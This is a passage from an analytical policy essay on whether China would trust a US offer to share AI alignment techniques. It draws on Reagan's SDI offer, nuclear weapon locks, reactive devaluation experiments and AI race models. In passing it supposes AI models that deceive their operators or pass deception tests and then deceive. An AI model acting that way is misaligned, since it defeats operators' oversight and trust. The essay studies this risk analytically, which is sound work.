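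The exchange was also fairly good evidence that the United States was not hoping for a Russian nuclear disaster. The United States paid for years of visits and joint work, an instalment cost in Quek's terms. But even a hostile United States would have wanted Russian warheads kept safe, because terrorists might have used a stolen one in New York. The payments were therefore clearer evidence of American concern about theft than of goodwill.

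Whatever trust the scientists built did not extend very far up the government. In a speech in Munich in February 2007, the year the exchange ended, Vladimir Putin accused the United States of overstepping its borders in every way. He was talking about NATO's expansion and the war in Iraq. A government judges its rival on much more than years of technical help.

### Reagan's promise to share missile defence

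On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to defend against nuclear missiles. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and its most ambitious versions would have shot down missiles from space. Within a week he told reporters that a future president could offer the defence to the Soviets to prove that they no longer needed their missiles.

Reagan's idea of sharing missile defense technology with the Soviet Union was not popular at home. In a televised debate in October 1984, the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, said he sharply disagreed with giving the Soviets some of America's most advanced technology. Reagan won the election easily, but Moscow could have concluded from the exchange that another president might not keep the promise.

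Reagan repeated the offer when he first met Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. The Nuclear Museum says Gorbachev did not find it credible and feared that SDI would give the United States an advantage in a first strike. The fear made sense even if the defence was poor. A system that would fail against thousands of Soviet missiles might still stop the few that survived an American attack, so a country with both missiles and a mediocre defence could be tempted to strike first.

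Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik in October 1986. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the declassified American record of the first afternoon, shows Reagan trying to address the Soviet fear that a missile shield would help the United States strike first. He told Gorbachev that the United States had no such intention and that the defence wasn't for attacking Soviet territory. He then proposed a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and the United States would share "the benefits of strategic defense". He argued that without missiles, neither country could combine a first strike with a shield.

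He also pointed out that the United States had offered to put nuclear weapons under international control when it was the only country that had them and could have "dictated to the whole world". This was evidence of actual restraint by a state with a decisive advantage, which Patell and Guest think is hard to provide in advance. Gorbachev moved on to his next question. The Soviet Union had rejected the American plan in 1946, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, and the two sides still saw the offer differently forty years later.

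Gorbachev said he couldn't take the American offer to share SDI seriously, because Washington would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines with him. He said that sharing SDI would be a second American revolution.

Reagan kept offering until the end of the summit. The National Security Archive's introduction to a collection of declassified documents (2016) says he made a personal plea in the final session, and Gorbachev answered that people in Moscow would call him a fool. By then the leaders had nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about testing SDI. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the Soviets wanted space-based defences to stay in the laboratory for ten years and that Reagan would not accept the limits on testing. The summit ended without an agreement. In his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With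 Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), Reagan said the American offer to eliminate ballistic missiles was still on the table.

### Why Gorbachev did not believe it

Under Reagan's proposal the missiles would be gone by 1996, but he had to leave office in January 1989, so his successors would have had to keep his promise. If each of the next two administrations had a 70% chance of keeping it, and SDI had a 30% chance of working, the Soviet Union would have had about a 15% chance of receiving a working defence. These figures are invented, but a Soviet planner would have been rash to assume much higher ones. A treaty would have improved the odds somewhat, although the United States could have withdrawn from it, as it later did from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

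American behaviour at the time also contradicted the promise. In December 1981 Reagan had blocked sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union over the repression in Poland. He lifted those sanctions in 1982, but Western countries still controlled exports of advanced technology.

Gorbachev's remark can be read as Bayesian reasoning. Suppose he began with the same numbers as the receiver in the first example, so that the offer alone would raise his probability that the United States was sincere from 0.3 to 0.46. Suppose he also thought that a country willing to share SDI had a 20% chance of refusing to share oil equipment, while a bluffing country had an 80% chance. The offer would double his odds from 3:7 to 6:7, and the refusal would then cut them by three-quarters to 3:14. He would end up at 0.18, below the 0.3 he started with.

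Like Gorbachev, Beijing could ask why Washington would share its best safety methods when it won't sell China its best AI chips. The argument is weaker for AI. SDI was a military technology, more sensitive than any oil drill, so it was odd to offer SDI while refusing to sell drills. A country that restricts chips but shares monitoring tools may just want its rival to be behind in AI but safe. Gorbachev's objection would apply fully only if the alignment technique also made Chinese AI more capable.

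The offer was also attached to a programme that Gorbachev feared. To accept it, he had to stop trying to confine SDI to the laboratory, which would have left the United States free to develop the system whether or not it later kept its promise. Even if the United States had wanted SDI to threaten the Soviet Union, it would have made the same offer, because doing so might have persuaded Moscow to stop objecting. The offer therefore gave Moscow little evidence of American intentions. The AI equivalent would be a president asking China not to worry about a huge American training run because the United States will share the safety methods it develops along the way.

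Declassified documents suggest that Reagan meant his offer to share SDI. At a top-secret meeting in February 1986, with no Soviet audience to impress, he reminded his advisers of the principle of sharing it when it was ready to deploy, according to the National Security Archive's account. Gorbachev could not see the minutes, and they would have shown him only that Reagan was sincere, not that the American government would follow him. Many of the officials who would have had to carry out the promise were less keen on giving the Soviets anything. Gorbachev may have misjudged Reagan's intentions but still been right to doubt that the Soviet Union would receive the technology.

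Moscow's attitude changed when the political relationship did. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, proposed that Russia and the United States build a global missile defence together. The technology was still mostly unproven, but his government no longer thought the Americans were likely to attack. The two sides held talks, but the idea faded after President Bush lost the election that year.

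### An offer that Washington doubted

Washington had been just as suspicious when Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, told Reagan the offer was "largely propaganda" and that Gorbachev was using Reagan's own dream of a nuclear-free world as bait to stop SDI. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, also thought that was the aim, but George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought the offer was an opportunity.

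According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet officials who drafted the plan thought the Americans would almost certainly reject it. They liked it because it gave them a strong negotiating position and good propaganda. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the general staff, reportedly reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its larger conventional forces. But Gorbachev thought Reagan might agree, and he wanted to restart stalled talks.

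Adelman and Shultz were therefore both partly right about the same proposal. Signalling models usually treat the sender as one person with one type, but a state's offer can come from people who want different things. A Chinese analyst might find that the scientists who wrote an American offer were worried about accidents, a trade official approved it as a bargaining chip, and the president wanted a ceremony. Since it would be hard to give this sender a single type, the analyst might do better to ask which of these people would still be in charge when the United States had to deliver.

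Reagan and Gorbachev both thought the best way to test an offer was to take it up. Reagan wrote in his diary in February 1986 that if Gorbachev's proposal was a publicity stunt, the Soviets would reveal this themselves. In April, Gorbachev complained to visiting members of Congress that if it was propaganda, the Americans could expose it by accepting. In its reply, the United States took up only one part of the plan, the removal of intermediate-range missiles. This led to more serious negotiations, and in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated those missiles and allowed each side to inspect the other's sites.

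Beijing could test an American offer of alignment techniques much more easily than Gorbachev could have tested the SDI offer. Many alignment techniques already exist, so Beijing could ask for one and see whether it arrived, whereas there was no SDI defence to hand over to Gorbachev.

### Where nuclear locks and alignment techniques differ

Alignment techniques also differ from nuclear locks in ways that change what an offer would convey.

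| | Nuclear lock | Alignment technique | Effect on the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger it addresses | People using a weapon without permission | An AI system acting against its operators' wishes | An offer casts more doubt on the sender's own technology |
| Effect on performance | Does not make the explosion bigger | May make the system more useful | The receiver has more reason to ask why the sender is sharing it |
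| Testing | Engineers can check whether the lock works | No test covers every kind of misbehaviour | The receiver may mistake an honest failure for sabotage |
| Useful life | Often many years | Perhaps only until the next generation of models | One offer says less about the sender's future conduct |
| Owner | The government | Mostly private companies | The receiver may doubt that the government can deliver |
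| Secrecy | Designs are secret | Researchers publish many methods | An official offer may add little to what the receiver already has |

The first difference matters most for the view that making an offer is an admission of fear. McNaughton could tell the Soviets about American locks without suggesting that American bombs were unreliable, but a president who offered Beijing a method for detecting deception by AI systems would cast doubt on the systems themselves, including any he relied on to defend Taiwan.

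The usual objection to comparing alignment techniques with nuclear weapon locks is a good one: alignment techniques can also improve an AI's performance. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes the locks as a precedent, but warns that the United States could advance China's AI capabilities while trying to make Chinese AI safer. It suggests that Washington might be better off avoiding technical cooperation and discussing risk management or incident reporting. The US–China talks of 2026 have mostly followed this approach. It is safer for the United States, but it would do little to convince Beijing of American goodwill, because a United States that meant to exploit China would also lose nothing by it.

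Nuclear locks were not perfectly neutral, though. In the 1960s, American officials worried that locks would make Soviet weapons more usable. A lock did not change a bomb's power, but it could have changed what the owner did with the bomb. Monitoring tools might have a similar effect on a Chinese company that had been afraid to release a powerful agent.

A receiver would also find it harder to work out why an alignment technique had failed than why a warhead lock had. If an American lock had jammed in a Pakistani warhead, engineers could probably have found the broken part. If a Chinese model passed an American deception test and then deceived its operators, Chinese engineers might never learn whether the test had a hidden flaw or was simply not good enough. The Americans might not know either, so Beijing could grow more suspicious even though nobody had cheated.

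Kennedy's officials controlled the locks they were talking about, but private companies may own the alignment techniques in an American offer. China would want to know whether those companies had agreed to the offer, or had already published the method, before it concluded anything about the president.

AI also has no equivalent yet of Hecker's long acquaintance with Russian weapons scientists. RAND says the locks show that past contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. American and Chinese AI researchers often know each other better than nuclear scientists did, because many studied at the same universities and publish at the same conferences. But much of the most advanced safety work now happens inside companies that see each other as competitors or suspect each other of theft. Hecker's good relations with his Chinese hosts made little difference after Cox's report.

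## Experiments on how people judge an adversary's concessions

We can't know from history whether Gorbachev would have believed Reagan's offer to share SDI if someone else had made it, but experimenters can test this sort of question by showing people the same proposal under different authors' names. Psychologists did this with an arms control proposal while Reagan and Gorbachev were in office, and the name made a large difference to how people judged it.

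### The same plan from different authors

*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a study that Ross carried out with Constance Stillinger and other psychologists. They asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons at once and abolish the rest over about fifteen years. Each pedestrian was told that Reagan, a group of policy analysts, or Gorbachev had proposed it. Among those told it was Reagan's plan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% of those told it was the analysts' and 44% of those told it was Gorbachev's.

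These percentages may not hold for Americans in general, because the participants were passersby rather than a representative sample. The 36-point gap between Gorbachev and the analysts is harder to dismiss, since everyone judged the same plan.

Ross and his colleagues also studied Stanford students who wanted their university to sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. The students compared two partial measures and tended to see a measure as a smaller concession if they believed the university was about to adopt it. Students and university trustees aren't strategic rivals, so people seem to devalue offers even when there is little hostility.

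In one of the three studies in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews liked a peace plan written by their own government less when the researchers told them it was Palestinian. In another, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

Jewish hawks in the study also distrusted their own government, which was dovish at the time. They thought a proposal attributed to the government was relatively bad for Jews and good for Palestinians, but Jewish doves did not. American hawks might react the same way if a president they considered soft on China offered Beijing alignment techniques, which would add to domestic opposition to the offer.

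In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined how people interpret a proposal's terms. Interpretation could matter a lot for AI proposals, whose terms are often vague. An American who reads that China has proposed "joint testing of advanced models" may imagine Chinese engineers inside OpenAI, but might imagine two teams comparing results if Britain had proposed it.

In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had proposed, and their opinion of it depended on whether they were told the other side had accepted or rejected it. Americans might therefore change their minds about an offer to Beijing once they heard Beijing's answer.

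### Biased receivers and receivers with a low prior

A plan's author is evidence about the plan, so these results may be partly reasonable even though they look like prejudice. Gorbachev was unlikely to propose a plan he thought was bad for the Soviet Union, and some plans that were good for the Soviet Union were bad for the United States.

Suppose a pedestrian would think there was a 20% chance that the plan favoured the Soviets if analysts had proposed it. She also thinks Gorbachev was five times as likely to propose a plan that favoured his side as to propose a fair one. When she hears that the plan is Gorbachev's, Bayes' rule raises her 20% to 56%. In the experiment, 56% of the pedestrians thought Gorbachev's plan was bad for the United States. The share of people who hold an opinion isn't the same as one person's probability, but the example shows that unbiased people could have produced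 a gap of this size.

Pedestrians who followed the news also had reason to suspect a catch when they heard Gorbachev's name. The plan closely resembles his proposal of January 1986. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986), Moscow offered in October 1985 to halve strategic forces if the United States halted SDI, and Gorbachev repeated that offer in his January plan. Ross mentions no such condition in his description of the survey. Gorbachev also had a motive to seek cuts, since the United States was building a new generation of more accurate long-range missiles, as von Hippel (2026) recalls in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*.

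A receiver can therefore remain suspicious after an offer for two different reasons. It may have a low prior, meaning it distrusted the sender so much beforehand that it still has doubts after giving the offer its proper weight. Or it may be biased and, because of who sent the offer, give it less weight than its own beliefs about how states behave would justify.

In the earlier example, an offer doubled an unbiased receiver's odds and raised its trust from 0.3 to 0.46. A biased receiver with the same prior might multiply the odds by only 1.4 and end up at 0.38. But an unbiased receiver that started at 0.05 would still trust the sender much less than that, so an observer can't detect bias just from how suspicious a government remains after an offer.

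If each offer were as informative as the first, an unbiased receiver that started with a 0.05 probability that the sender was benign would think the sender more likely benign than not after five offers. A biased receiver that started with the same probability would need nine, and one that gave an adversary's offers no weight would never reach that conclusion.

Bias can also affect the estimates an analyst puts into Bayes' rule. An analyst who doesn't want to be reassured can decide that an exploitative state would be just as likely as a benign one to make the offer. Even if he then applies the rule correctly, the offer won't change his view of the other state's intentions. His estimate may be right, and an experimenter can't easily tell whether he based it on past offers or on a dislike of Americans.

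### Reassuring people who are already reassured

Costly signals are supposed to overcome suspicion of an adversary. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested this with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The signals were most likely to change the beliefs of people who needed reassurance least, so they increased disagreement. Kertzer and his co-authors attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's outlook and resist information that doesn't.

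Some of this could happen without bias. If an offer doubles the odds for everyone, a person who starts at a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.67, and a sceptic who starts at 0.05 rises to about 0.10. The gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to 57, although both gave the offer the same weight. A better test of bias is whether the sceptic's odds rose by the same factor as everyone else's. Even if they rose by less, the sceptic may have a sensible reason, such as believing that Iran would have signed any deal that lifted the sanctions.

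This is discouraging for a sender whether or not bias is involved. An American offer might make the Chinese analysts who already favour cooperation more confident but have little effect on the others, who may be the ones Xi listens to.

People also seem to find hostile signals easier to believe than friendly ones. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took other states' aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of conciliatory ones. Kim calls this a negativity bias.

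An unbiased person would also do this to some extent, because hostile states make friendly gestures more often than friendly states make threats. Suppose a benign state would act aggressively 10% of the time and an exploitative one 60%. An aggressive act then cuts the odds that the state is benign by a factor of six, which more than cancels two offers that each double them. Washington made its distillation accusation and announced the AI dialogue in the same month. Chinese observers who reasoned like this, or like Kim's respondents, probably learned more from the accusation than from the announcement.

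### A game in which players know the odds

Yoder and Haynes told each player exactly how likely the other was to be benign, so a low prior could not be mistaken for bias. Their game followed Kydd's two-round model of reassurance. The 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played at Purdue University in Indiana over 18 sessions, which produced 8,046 observations.

In each game, the computer paired two players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Both knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The best outcome in the second round paid a dollar. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Between the rounds, players could earn 50 cents by correctly guessing their partner's type, and they said how confident they were.

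The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth least, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. When it was worth most, they made nearly 85%. A partner's cooperation also raised players' trust more when the stakes were higher. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the stakes in the first had been moderate.

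The model predicted that every benign pair would cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, but benign pairs cooperated much less than that. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their cooperation rate was just over 40% at the stakes where it was highest. Even when players knew there was a two-thirds chance that their partner was benign, the rate never rose above 54%. When the chance was one-third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at the middling stakes where Kydd's mechanism should work best.

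Many benign players earned less because they were too pessimistic. Yoder and Haynes calculated when a benign player would have earned more by cooperating in the first round, given how the other students actually played. In those cases, benign players refused to cooperate 43.4% of the time. When the chance of a benign partner was two-thirds and the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents, while refusing earned 65.

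These pessimists also learned less from what their partners did. After seeing the partner cooperate, their trust rose by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Players chose whether to cooperate, so this comparison doesn't prove that pessimism made them refuse. But a low prior can't easily explain the difference, because the players had been told the odds.

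The participants played against other students, with no national rivalry or history between them, so reactive devaluation played no part in the experiment. A Chinese official judging an American offer would presumably have both the students' pessimism and the pedestrians' distrust of a rival's proposals. But a government has more reason to think hard than a student who loses 30 cents by being too cautious.

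Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait only some people have. If so, the response to an American offer may depend a lot on who is advising Xi. The stakes matter too. A swap of evaluations that neither side minded giving away would resemble the games with the smallest first round, in which hostile players made more than 40% of the cooperative moves.

### From participants to governments

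Governments make decisions in groups, and groups may be harder to reassure. In a large experiment that Kertzer ran with other co-authors, groups initially thought an adversary was more resolved, meaning more willing to stand firm in a dispute, than individuals did. Groups also changed their minds less in response to new information, so first impressions may have mattered more than later signals. The experiment measured judgements of resolve, and its results may not carry over to judgements about whether a rival is benign. If they do, a committee in Beijing might be less moved by an offer than its members would be individually.

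Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon put a similar question to members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, in a survey experiment published in 2018. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a leader seem more resolved to the politicians, as they did to the public. How credible the politicians found the signals varied with their views on foreign policy, but not with their military or political experience. Because this experiment also tested signals of resolve, it supports the idea that politicians respond to costly signals but doesn't show that a costly signal would reassure them.

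Officials may differ from students without behaving any more as Kydd's model predicts. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials would probably come closer to the model if they reasoned better than students. But they also cite an earlier experiment in which military officers made different choices from undergraduates, gathered less information before deciding, and were more reluctant to do nothing.

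Most of the participants in these experiments were American or Israeli. Chinese officials have different memories of American offers and work in a system that punishes different mistakes. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs discounted an adversary's proposals, which is a reason to expect the same in China, but the size of the effect there could be quite different.

A survey experiment can show whether people judge the same offer differently depending on who makes it. It can also show how the public might react, which matters to a president who has to defend an offer at home. But a respondent usually has a few minutes and a paragraph of text, while a government has weeks, spies, and engineers who can try the technique. Reactive devaluation should therefore distort Beijing's view of American motives more than its view of whether a monitoring tool works. A government can also denounce an offer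 in public and use the technique in private, which a survey would not reveal.

An experiment on alignment offers could measure bias better than the arms-control survey did. Researchers could describe the same monitoring tool to Chinese AI analysts and say that it came from the US government, from Anthropic or from a research institute in Singapore. Before hearing about the offer, the analysts would estimate the probability that Washington was benign, and the probabilities that a benign Washington and an exploitative one would make such an offer. If an analyst answered 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, Bayes' rule would raise her probability that Washington was benign to 0.46 after the offer. If she said 0.35, she would be giving the offer less weight than her own answers implied. An analyst who answered 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 would be consistent if she stayed at 0.3, because she thought both kinds of Washington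 were equally likely to make the offer.

To check whether the guesses were biased, the researchers could ask other analysts the same questions about an unnamed state with the same record. If analysts thought an exploitative state was much more likely to make the offer when it was called the United States, the name would be affecting their guesses. Their answers might still differ from what they would report at work, because an analyst risks nothing by telling a researcher that an American offer seems sincere but might risk her career by telling her superiors.

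## Whether a rival warned of danger speeds up or slows down

One objection to sharing alignment techniques is that the rival might speed up its own AI programme, even if it judged the offer without bias. If Washington sent Beijing a way of catching deceptive models, Chinese leaders might conclude that very powerful AI was close and that they needed to hurry. People who favour sharing usually expect a rival that understands the danger to be more careful.

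A rival warned of danger could speed up or slow down, depending on what it infers from the offer. It might infer that AI is dangerous for everyone, that the sender is about to slow down, and how far ahead the sender is. From an American offer of deception tests, for example, Beijing could infer that advanced models deceive people, that American companies will spend more time testing, and that American models are already capable enough to need the tests.

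The most relevant models come from economists and political scientists who study races in which haste can cause a disaster. None of these models includes an offer of alignment techniques. The racers start out knowing some facts about the danger and each other's progress, and in some models they learn more by watching. An offer would change a rival's beliefs about the same facts, so the models help predict its response, but applying them this way is an inference.

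### A warning about a shared danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and AI oversight institutions, rises at a constant speed g, which is below one. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β.

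If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep level with the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. The firms can't sustain pacing if the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is lower than the extra growth from racing, (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is higher than that. Between these two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can persist, and what a firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

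In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Their firms already know the hazard, but suppose a rival thought it was 0.3 and a warning raised its estimate to 0.7. The rival would then consider slowing down, but only if it expected the sender to do the same. It would slow down regardless of what the sender did only if its estimate were above 1.

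The warning might also convince the rival that AI is more powerful than it had thought. If the rival raised its estimate of α from 2 to 3 at the same time, the cutoffs would rise to 1 and 1.5, and a hazard of 0.7 would no longer stop it racing. A warning slows a rival down only if it raises the rival's fear of an accident more than its hopes of an advantage.

Governments may be easier to persuade than these firms, which care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society. They think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. But if Chan is right that Chinese leaders expect a slow takeoff, those leaders start with a low estimate of the hazard, and one warning may not raise that estimate past the first cutoff.

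### Safer technology and riskier use

Offering alignment techniques warns a rival of a danger but also reduces it, which can make the rival less careful. American officials feared that coded locks would have this effect on Soviet leaders. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows when this effect, called risk compensation, cancels or reverses the benefit of safer technology.

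In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology successfully. There are three levels of knowledge, and in each period a state has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or, once it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment is completely safe at the highest level. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses the race, and 0 if it wins. The parameter e, called enmity, measures how much a state minds its rival winning.

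In one example, e is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state at the second level deploys it. If both states are at that level and the strongest version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster, both choose the weaker version, and the race has a 9% chance of ending in disaster. If a shared technique then reduces the danger of the strongest version to 19%, both states switch to that version, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to 20%. The technique would have to reduce the danger of the strongest version to about 8% to make the two states safer than they were without it.

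If one state is ahead, restraint breaks down in two steps as the strongest version becomes safer. When its risk falls below about 20%, both states would deploy it if the laggard caught up. Below about 17%, both deploy it immediately, including the laggard, which understands the technology less well.

Risk compensation does less harm between bitter enemies. With e at 0.6 instead of 0.3, two states at the second level would deploy the strongest version even if it had a 22% chance of causing a disaster. Reducing this to 19% would lower the chance that the race ends in disaster from 23% to 20%, because their behaviour wouldn't change. Sharing techniques with China would therefore help if Chinese companies will deploy their strongest agents anyway, because better monitoring makes those agents safer. But if they are holding an agent back out of fear, slightly better monitoring may persuade them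 to release it.

Stafford and colleagues discuss a state giving techniques to its rival but do not model it. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their work with rival powers until it substantially reduces the danger. They also suggest working on the safety of less powerful versions of the technology, so that states have a reason to choose those instead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping level with a safety threshold that is rising quickly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and from 1 to 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.45, the firms could not have sustained pacing before, but now each would slow down even if the other raced.

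The two models differ partly because Stafford and colleagues consider an improvement in the safety of today's technology, while Fudenberg and Koh consider faster safety progress from now on. A state that expects better safety methods next year has a reason to wait for them, but a state that receives one good method this year and expects no more has a reason to use it now. A single transfer is therefore more likely to cause risk compensation than a steady supply of methods.

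Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If the laboratories started with an extra year's worth of safety knowledge and kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39%.

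But the laboratories would probably not keep to the same speed. In Gan's model, slowing down is worthwhile because it gives safety research more time. If the remaining danger is 64% smaller, each extra month also removes 64% less danger, so the laboratories would have more reason to hurry, and some of the benefit would disappear. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an illustration, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

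### A promise to slow down

An offer may suggest that the sender is about to slow down, since testing and monitoring take time. A rival that believed this might relax, or it might see a chance to overtake.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Once the danger is high compared with the profits from further progress, each firm wants to stop only if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. If the news arrives late, each firm would rather stop second, and may wait until it is sure the other has stopped. If the news is very slow, both may keep going until a disaster happens.

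They then suppose that each firm thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust, both firms race until the disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With a middling level of trust, they might stop at once or never stop. Faster monitoring can then make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting.

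Beijing would therefore have reason to wait for evidence that American companies had slowed down, whatever it inferred from an offer. It has little such evidence so far. The Trump administration rejected Amodei's proposal for pacing, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September sets no limit on speed. Gan says the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each laboratory would still gain as much as before by going faster.

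Chinese officials would also have trouble checking whether companies had slowed down, because companies can improve models for months before releasing them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, so either firm can race in secret and build a lead before the other reacts. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.

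A warning about danger makes secrecy easier to tolerate. With α, β and g as in the first example, a discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard of 0.7, the two firms can sustain pacing if the delay is at most about 0.20 units of time. If the hazard is 0.9, the delay can be up to about 0.61, because a firm that secretly races for the same time expects to lose more from a disaster. A rival that took the danger more seriously could therefore accept a promise to slow down with less proof, if it also believed that the sender saw the danger the same way.

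The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could shorten the delay, but they would reassure Beijing only if they reported to someone who could tell Chinese officials what they found. An American evaluator who reported only to the US government would leave those officials as uncertain as before.

Even a real slowdown might not achieve much if only one side slowed down. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories get through the dangerous period in 18 months. A common rule limiting how much computing power they use for capability research would extend it to 69 months, but if only one laboratory follows the rule, the others slow down only partway. Requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 54%, while the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

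In Gan's model, the race also ends if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Advocates of sharing alignment techniques with China usually want to publish safety work but keep capabilities private. They have good reasons to keep capabilities private, and Gan himself notes that real publication reaches foreign rivals and is slower and less complete than in his model. But sharing only alignment techniques would leave the prize for winning in place, and that prize is the main reason the laboratories in his model hurry.

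### How far ahead the sender is

An offer can also reveal how far ahead the sender is. Released models already give Beijing a rough idea of what American companies can do, so it would mostly learn about unreleased models. For example, offering a test for a kind of deception that no public model is capable of would suggest that an unreleased model is capable of it.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied whether states take more or fewer risks when they know each other's capabilities. Each state in their model has a fixed research capability and gives up some performance to make its technology safer. The winner of the race deploys the technology, and the safety level it chose is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − η, where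 η is again enmity.

Suppose the state with the better performance always wins. If both states' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a small lead has to give up some safety to stay ahead. If each state knows only its own capability, its safety level is that capability divided by 1 + η, again up to 1.

In a small example, η is 0.9 and the leader's capability is 1:

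| Laggard's capability | Lead | Chance of disaster if capabilities are private | Chance of disaster if they are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 47% | 94% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 47% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 47% | 0% |

When capabilities are private, the leader takes the same risk against every rival because it doesn't know how far behind its rival is. Publishing capabilities removes the danger if the rival is far behind and doubles it if the rival is close.

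Whether openness is safer on average depends on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how reliably a small performance lead wins the race. In their main example, public information is riskier than private information only if decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. They think races become more decisive as the technology gets closer, because researchers better understand what it will take to finish. An offer that reveals the sender's lead would therefore be riskier late in a race than early.

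Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In October 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information might have prevented this build-up. Also in October 1957, the launch of the satellite Sputnik publicly demonstrated Soviet progress, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own satellite programme.

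These cases fit the theory imperfectly, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was also the first Soviet long-range missile. The Americans were reacting to a boast and a demonstration of the same technology at the same time, so it's hard to be sure which one made them hurry.

The models differ on whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard with a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on technology it barely understands if it would hate to lose. Once it catches up, it can deploy a weaker version it understands better, so the race becomes safer. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose only once and can't wait to learn more, so a close rival only gives them a reason to cut corners. Both models imply less risk when the laggard is too far behind to have much chance.

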